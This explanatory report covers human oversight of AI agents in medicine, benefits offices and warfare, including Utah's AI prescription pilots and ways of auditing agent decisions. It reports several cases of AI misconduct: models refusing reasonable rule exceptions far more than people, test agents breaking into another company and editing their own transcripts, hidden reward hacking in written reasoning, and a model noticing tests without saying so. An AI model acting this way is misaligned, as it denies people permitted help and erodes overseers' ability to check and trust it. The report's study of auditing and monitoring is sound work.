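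Doctors, too, can be misled by a language model's errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases each, with diagnostic advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was all correct. Their training did not fully protect them, even though they were free to ignore the advice. The experiment does not show how either group would have done without advice.

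In other studies, the person made the result worse. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The language models, given the full scenarios, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using whatever they normally would at home. Much of the drop occurred because people left information out of their messages, so it was not purely a failure of override. But the result is evidence against the idea that patients' own judgment will catch a chatbot's bad advice.

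Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges were worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct before trial, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Bail decisions also involve values that a prediction leaves out, so a judge may have good reasons for an override that does badly on this measure.

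A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) helps explain these results. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the people alone when they were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human review therefore seems most promising where the reviewer knows something that the system does not. Ruth's nurse knew about the newer note, whereas a second doctor reading the same summary as the agent would have had much less to add.

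### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing the gradual removal of human approval on real patients. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular rules for a company in return for safeguards and data. Two companies have used this arrangement to let software prescribe drugs.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) described the Doctronic pilot as the first state-approved program in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs and allergies. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It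 may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October, goes further by letting the AI issue new prescriptions, but only for acne and only from a short list of topical treatments. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

Both pilots loosen supervision in three stages. The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed although it is titled a draft.

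| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each decision before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A physician checks a sample | 5–10% every month | Every week |
| True error rate still possible after a perfect first stage | 1.2% | 3% |
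| True error rate still possible after two perfect stages | 0.24% | 0.6% |

The last two rows follow from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably possible is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

This gives p = 2.95% for n = 100 and p = 0.6% for n = 500, or approximately 3/n. A perfect record over Nolla's first 100 patients would therefore be good evidence against an error rate of one in ten, but it would not rule out a rate of one in forty.

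The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that she will miss some. If she notices only half, finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. Utah could measure how many errors physicians catch by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue. Airports test luggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto their screens.

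An average can also hide a problem with one drug. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, so 250 patients is about 1.3 per drug. The list includes vitamin C and melatonin, but also apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. Even a perfect first stage would provide almost no evidence about flecainide. Nolla's pilot looks safer on this point despite its smaller numbers, because its few drugs are much less likely to cause serious injury. But Nolla's AI also has to decide whether the patient has acne, whereas Doctronic's can rely on an earlier prescriber's diagnosis.

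After seven months, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and declined to renew in the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

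For every 1,000 requests, that means about 720 recommended renewals and 65 objections. Second physicians overruled about 43 of the objections, so if they were right, two in three objections were mistaken. But nobody rechecked the 655 or so renewals that the first reviewer accepted, so the procedure could reveal needless objections but not mistakes that the AI and the first physician had both missed. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review, which would be more informative if it included a sample of the accepted renewals.

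Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, since running out of medication can also harm patients. But a retuned system approves cases that the old one would have referred to a physician, and these are probably the harder ones. Results from before the change provide little evidence about these cases, so the count of patients should arguably start again.

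In an April statement signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had heard about the agreement only once the system was live, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that practicing doctors had vetted the plan, that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, and that the pilot therefore already met the normal standard of care.

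This was a good answer in April, but it holds only for the pilot's first stage. After that, a patient could collect a drug before any physician has seen the decision. The officials say that in the second stage a clinician must review each renewal soon after the AI issues it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases at that point, which would leave the other 90% unreviewed, but the signed agreement requires a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

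Several people can still stop a renewal after the physician steps back. The patient can ask for a human review at any time. Pharmacists see the prescription before the patient takes the drug, can tell that the renewal came from an AI system, and have the competence and authority to send it to a Doctronic physician. But Doctronic's own proposal describes pharmacists as overburdened, and the pilot gives them one more thing to check. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The Medical Licensing Board can only advise, though it now has a joint working group with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

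The companies carry most of the malpractice risk. Doctronic's agreement does not limit an injured patient's legal remedies against the company, and Doctronic must cover claims against the state that arise from the pilot. The state's licensing division has promised not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided they have no direct contact with the patient or other providers. This seems fair, because the physician did not make the decision, and it keeps her out of the moral crumple zone. The promise does not prevent a patient from suing her, but the patient would have to show what the physician herself did wrong.

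The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which governs Nolla's pilot, bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Many developers' terms exclude or limit such liability. The clause gives Nolla a reason to keep its physicians attentive after the state stops requiring them to check every case.

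### Four designs and what they cost

A deployer can choose which decisions a person sees, when she sees them and what happens if she does nothing. Four designs are common, and a deployer can combine them.

A stakes threshold lets an agent act alone on small matters but requires it to ask a person before acting on large ones. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for medicine. A person would have to intervene when a decision is high-risk or irreversible, and the system would record who intervened. The record helps only if that person had real power over the decision.

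The staff time needed for approvals is easy to control. If 2% of the hospital's 10,000 monthly purchases exceed $5,000 and each takes five minutes to check, the buyer spends about 17 hours a month on approvals. Checking every purchase would take 833 hours, or about five full-time jobs. But the threshold misses problems in smaller purchases. An agent can overpay by a few dollars on each one without triggering a check, or split a $9,000 order into two to avoid one. A second limit on total spending with each supplier would catch the split orders, but not the overpayments. Price is also a poor measure of stakes in medicine, where deciding who gets a bed may involve no purchase but can lead to a patient's death.

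A delay, such as the hospital buyer's one-hour window, gives a person time to cancel a decision before it takes effect. Suppose 1% of orders are bad, each bad order costs $2,000, and the buyer cancels 30% of the bad orders in time. The delay then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.3 × $2,000 = $6 per order, so it is worth having if an hour's wait costs less than $6. This is true for most supplies, but an hour is far too long for a patient who needs intensive care now. A delay also only slows decisions down when nobody is reviewing them, so a deployer should check how often people cancel. If the agent makes known mistakes and the buyer has not cancelled an order in six months, she has probably stopped reading the orders.

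With an appeal, the decision takes effect first, and the person it harmed can then ask somebody to reverse it. This suits public decisions about money, which an office can usually pay later. Appeals save staff time because staff review only disputed cases, but the people who were harmed have to do the work of disputing them. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If one in five of those 100 claimants appeals, and the reviewer corrects 80% of their cases, 16 people get their money and 84 do not. Claimants who are ill, busy or unaware of the mistake are the least likely to appeal. The office can reduce the problem by reviewing a random sample of uncontested refusals. Whoever hears the appeal also needs the power to reverse the decision, unlike the finance workers who could only apologize to customers.

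The last design is a default for when nobody answers. Every approval step needs one, though deployers can easily forget to choose it. When Ruth's nurse rang the consultant, the agent's decision stood by default while she waited. This was a bad default because moving Daniel into the bed was the step nobody could undo.

The better default is usually the outcome that is easier to reverse. If the agent wants to cancel a standing order for an antibiotic and the buyer is away, the order should continue, because the hospital can use surplus stock later but cannot treat patients with a drug it has run out of. Every option for the bed had a drawback. Holding it empty for 24 minutes could have harmed Daniel. The hospital could instead have passed the question to a second doctor after three minutes, but it would have had to pay for another doctor on call. That is expensive if the agent makes only three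 serious errors a year, although the same doctor could also answer other calls on the ward.

The other side of a deal can also exploit the default. If silence counts as approval, a supplier's agent can send its worst offers late on a Friday, or send more than the buyer can read before the deadline. If silence counts as refusal, sending too many offers blocks the hospital's legitimate purchases. Refusal is generally the safer default for large sums, and the hospital can limit how many offers one supplier may have open at a time.

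None of these designs helps much when a patient cannot judge a health chatbot's advice. An override is useful to her only if someone else can use it, such as a nurse who automatically receives every message that describes repeated inhaler use with little relief.

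## Who interprets the instruction, and whether the decision can be explained

Suppose a health chatbot must pass every message about repeated inhaler use to a nurse. Someone or something has to decide whether three doses in one night count as "repeated". The developer can decide this in advance by writing a number into the software. If the instruction is in ordinary English, the model decides separately for each message.

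Interpretation here means deciding what a rule or goal requires in a particular case, though the word can also mean finding out afterwards why a model decided as it did. The two are connected because people must know how a model interpreted a rule before they can challenge that interpretation.

### When a person's approval explains little

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that language-model agents take over so much initiative and interpretation that a person's later judgment has little effect. The argument is about agents that combine battlefield data and help manage the fighting. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents, but the US defense department announced in January 2026 that it would develop them.

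The argument depends on four features of these agents. The table gives a military example of each and a possible equivalent in a benefits office.

| Feature | On the battlefield | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Sends another drone when the evidence looks thin | Decides whether to ask a family for another document |
| Interpretation | Works out which truck is likely to hold a hostage | Decides whether a gift counts as income |
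| Pursuit of goals | Splits an order into smaller tasks and reorders them | Splits "clear the backlog" into tasks and takes the quick cases first |
| Memory | Treats a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern preceded an ambush | Doubts a payslip because an earlier one from the same employer was false |

Davidovic proposes that human judgment should, at a minimum, form part of an ordinary explanation of why an outcome happened. Which target an army strikes depends mainly on the commander's aims and on the data used to identify possible targets. If an AI agent interprets the aims and selects the data, the officer's approval of the strike explains very little about why that target was hit.

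Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. A policeman tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. He leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. She charges an innocent man, and the explanation is the policeman's omission rather than her signature on the papers.

The same thing can happen in a benefits office. Suppose a family can get food stamps today if its gross monthly income is $150 or less, and must otherwise wait up to 45 days. The family earned $130 and received $40 from an uncle. The agent counts the $40 as income and reports to the caseworker, "Income $170, over the limit." She approves the refusal, as almost anyone would. If the $40 was a loan the family has to repay, the agent's reading of "income", rather than the caseworker's approval, explains the refusal.

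However, two of Davidovic's premises often fail outside war. The first is that there is too much data for people to check the agent's selection, so only another AI system could supervise it. A family's file may have twenty pages, which a caseworker can read if her employer gives her the time. The second, which Davidovic leaves unstated, is that nobody outside the system can supply the missing fact. If the office tells the family that it counted the $40, they can explain that the money was a loan, whereas the people in a truck receive no such notice.

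In triage, the argument depends on whether the clinician can see the patient. A nurse at the emergency desk can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, whatever rating the agent gives him, so her judgment still counts. A consultant at home who hears only the agent's summary is in the same position as the prosecutor. In the intensive-care example, a phone call to the consultant would have protected Ruth only if it had mentioned her newer note.

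A rule about when to ask a person can still leave the agent to decide when to ask. An instruction to "refer unusual cases" requires the model to judge which cases are unusual, whereas ordinary software can enforce a $5,000 purchase limit without interpretation. Davidovic recommends building in some controls that no language model interprets. This is good advice for a benefits office too, but such controls work only for conditions that can be stated exactly.

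Davidovic also warns governments against relying too heavily on human judgment where it has no real effect, because doing so distracts them from testing and other safeguards. That seems right, but the prosecutor example does not show that responsibility disappears, since we would blame the policeman for hiding the video. If an agent selected the evidence, we can ask who let it decide what the approver would see.

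### Rules that models refused to bend

Davidovic worries that agents will stray from what people meant. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) found the opposite fault, that models follow the wording of a rule when most people would make an exception. The researchers gave ten scenarios to 303 Americans and thirteen models. Each scenario stated a policy and then a case that broke it, at one of six levels of seriousness. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake asks you to pay no more than $10, but the cheapest costs between $10.01 and $25.

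When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it. When a shirt had arrived torn, 72.7% accepted its return despite a policy that returned shirts must be in their original condition. In the food-stamp scenario, 79.1% would have helped a family whose income was $151, one dollar over the limit. People became stricter as the violation grew. Most would deliver a pizza a hundredth of a mile outside the permitted radius, but 90.6% refused to go 15 miles beyond it.

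The models usually refused whatever the size of the violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step only slightly reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

The researchers then trained two models further on people's yes-or-no answers, either alone or with their explanations. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' refusal rates and people's.

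| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training GPT-4o on 50 explanations per scenario worked much better than training it on 303 plain answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. Their Gemini results support this only weakly, because plain answers worked slightly better for that model. The GPT-4o comparison is also incomplete, because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for at least half of the scenarios.

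The improvement on unfamiliar scenarios is more impressive, because training on flour prices made a model's decisions about late essays and loans more like people's. The models were most lenient at the same levels where people were most lenient, so they had not simply learned to say yes more often.

Matching people's refusal rates is still a questionable aim for a public office. At an income of $151, about one person in five would have turned the family away. A model that matched this perfectly would also refuse one such family in five, at random. (With randomness turned off, the fine-tuned models nearly always gave the same answer to the same case.) An office needs a single answer from somebody with the authority to give it. The caseworker may also have no legal power to waive the limit, in which case the strict models were right, unlike most of the people.

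The flour case is different because the friend is the principal and can change her own rule. A sensible shopper might call her, but the experiment required a yes or no, so it cannot show whether an agent would have asked. In the torn shirt case, the policy is surely better read as concerning damage the customer caused.

The newest models in the experiment, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Their developers have since released much stronger models, and the results cannot show whether those are equally strict. The reasoning models tested, such as o1, were no more flexible than the others. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues published all ten scenarios, so a deployer could run them on a current model, preferably after adding its own policies.

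A strict reading of an instruction is also an interpretation, and a deployer can end up with one that nobody in the organisation chose. With fine-tuning, the people who write the training answers choose the interpretation. In this experiment, they were paid online participants. A benefits office should instead use explanations from its own experienced caseworkers, and have the person responsible for the policy approve them.

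### What each kind of evidence can prove

Suppose the family with the uncle appeals. A court or auditor could look at five kinds of evidence about why the agent refused them.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | What the agent opened, sent and changed, and when | Doesn't show why, and an agent may be able to alter it |
| Reasoning written before the decision | That the model took up a point it mentions | Silence about a point proves little |
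| Explanation given afterwards | The reason the office has committed itself to | The model may have written it to fit the answer |
| Repeated tests with altered facts | Whether a fact usually changes the decision | Requires the same model, instructions and memory |
| Readings of internal activity | That the model probably registered something it did not write | The tools make mistakes, and few outsiders can use them |

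A log is the best evidence of what happened. If it shows that the agent never opened the uncle's letter about the loan, the family has a strong case without any theory of how language models work. But the agent must not be able to change the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR later found the agents had researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts". About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated had successful alterations, all of them small, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A benefits agent is much less likely to attempt this, but storing its log where it has no write access takes little effort.

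### Reasoning that leaves things out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the agent wrote "the letter calls this a loan, but I will count it as income", that would be strong evidence for the family. But if it wrote nothing about the letter, a court could not infer that the letter did not affect the decision.

Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally also affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model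 did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, became 126 at the end, with 46 unmentioned. Mentioned shortcuts fell from 89 to 80, so all of the growth was in unmentioned ones. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The first run was not part of any production model, and even at its end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so written reasoning is still worth keeping. But an auditor who relies on it should ask the developer whether training ever penalised its content.

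Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

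### Explanations given afterwards

An explanation that a model gives after deciding is even weaker evidence of how it decided. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether to buy the flour at $10.01 under three ethical theories. It refused each time, but its reason changed with the theory. When told to consider consequences, it wrote that the friend might be upset. When told to consider duties, it wrote that following the instruction was a duty, and when told to consider virtues, it cited honesty and trustworthiness. At most one of these reasons could have produced the refusal. The prompt in the humanities grants case also asked for an answer before a reason, and it left the key term undefined.

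A correct-looking explanation does not guarantee a matching decision either, as when ChatGPT Health named signs of danger and still advised patients to wait.

Okada and colleagues tested a different kind of statement, about responsibility. After every round of their foraging game, each player divided the credit or blame with its partner. The researchers compared these statements with how much weight the player's choices gave to its partner's results. People who gave their partners more weight were less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame (a correlation of −0.25). Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, after the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were.

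Okada and colleagues conclude that supervisors should not rely on agents' reports about themselves, but their evidence is limited. They tested one model, and even among people the correlation explains only about 6% of the variation. The agents' statements also had some connection to their behavior, because agents that took more risk than their partners accepted more responsibility. Among people, this link was stronger after failures than after successes, but among the agents it was weaker after failures, which is when investigations usually take place.

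A later explanation is still useful because it commits the office to a reason that the family can check and dispute. If the office says it refused them because their income was $170, the appeal depends on whether that reason is true and lawful, even if the model would have refused them anyway.

### Running the decision again

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing one fact and repeating the decision. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying agents through observation and experiments like this one, alongside work on their internal mechanisms. It notes that an agent's behavior depends on its memory, tools and surroundings as well as on the model. A fair test therefore has to restore all of these as they were at the original decision.

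Suppose the auditor runs the family's case 50 times unchanged and the agent refuses it 47 times. She then labels the $40 as a loan and runs the case another 50 times, and the agent refuses it 3 times. That is strong evidence that the treatment of the $40 decided the case. She could test for discrimination the same way, by changing only the family's surname.

If the agent refuses in only 28 of the 50 unchanged runs, the original decision was close to a coin toss. The family could fairly object to that, whatever reason the office gave them.

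Changing one fact at a time can also mislead the auditor. Suppose the family's form also lacked a signature, and the agent treated that as a separate ground for refusal. The agent would still refuse if the auditor corrected only the income or added only the signature. Neither fact would seem to matter, though each was enough by itself to cause the refusal. The auditor has to change both together to discover this.

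None of this is possible without access to the model. METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either, according to Henry. A deployer that rents a model should therefore have a contract that requires the developer to keep the relevant version for as long as people can appeal.

### Reading a model's internal activity

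While a language model works, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the original, the more information the description must carry. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model had apparently registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

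This could matter a great deal in a discrimination case, where the thought that decided the outcome may never have been written down. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A court should expect any expert who presents such a reading to do the same kind of checking.

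A narrower tool is a detector for one particular signal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and detectors built to find it. Even a good detector can be weak evidence about a single decision. Suppose one catches 95% of the cases where an agent relied on a claimant's ethnicity and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the agent did so in 1 case in 200, the detector would correctly flag 95 of 20,000 decisions and wrongly flag 398. Only about 19% of the flagged claimants would have suffered discrimination. The detector would still be very useful, because the auditor could rerun 493 cases instead of 20,000.

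Anthropic has a similar view of its own tools. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An investigator can reasonably use them to find leads, but they are a weak basis for deciding a case against the other evidence. They also require access to the model's internals, which a claimant will hardly ever have unless the developer cooperates or a court orders it.

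### What a decision record must contain

To contest the refusal, the family needs to know which facts the agent used, where each one came from and how it applied the rule to them. They do not need to see the model's activations. Telling them only "income over the limit" is not enough, because the mistake was in what the agent counted as income. They also need to know the deadline for a written appeal and the name of someone with the power to change the decision.

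The office has to keep more information than it sends out. Its record should list the documents the agent had but did not open or use, since the policeman's video would never appear in a list of the evidence he passed on. It should also contain the wording of the rule and the agent's instructions on that day, the model version, and anything the agent drew from memory, which is easy to overlook. If the agent doubted a payslip because it remembered an earlier fraud by the same employer, two families with identical papers could get different answers, and without a record of that memory, nobody reading the two files could tell why.

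The record should also show who could have stopped the refusal, what the agent showed them, how long they had, and whether they changed anything. A four-second approval is evidence about the approver's workload as well as the decision. The office should keep the model's written reasoning for auditors but should not send it to the family as the reason for the refusal.

Some of this material is sensitive because an agent's memory may include other families' details, but an independent reviewer can examine it without passing it on. The letter to the family can be short: "We counted the $40 you received from your uncle on 3 May as income, which put you $20 over the limit. If it was a loan, tell us by 30 June and a caseworker will decide again."
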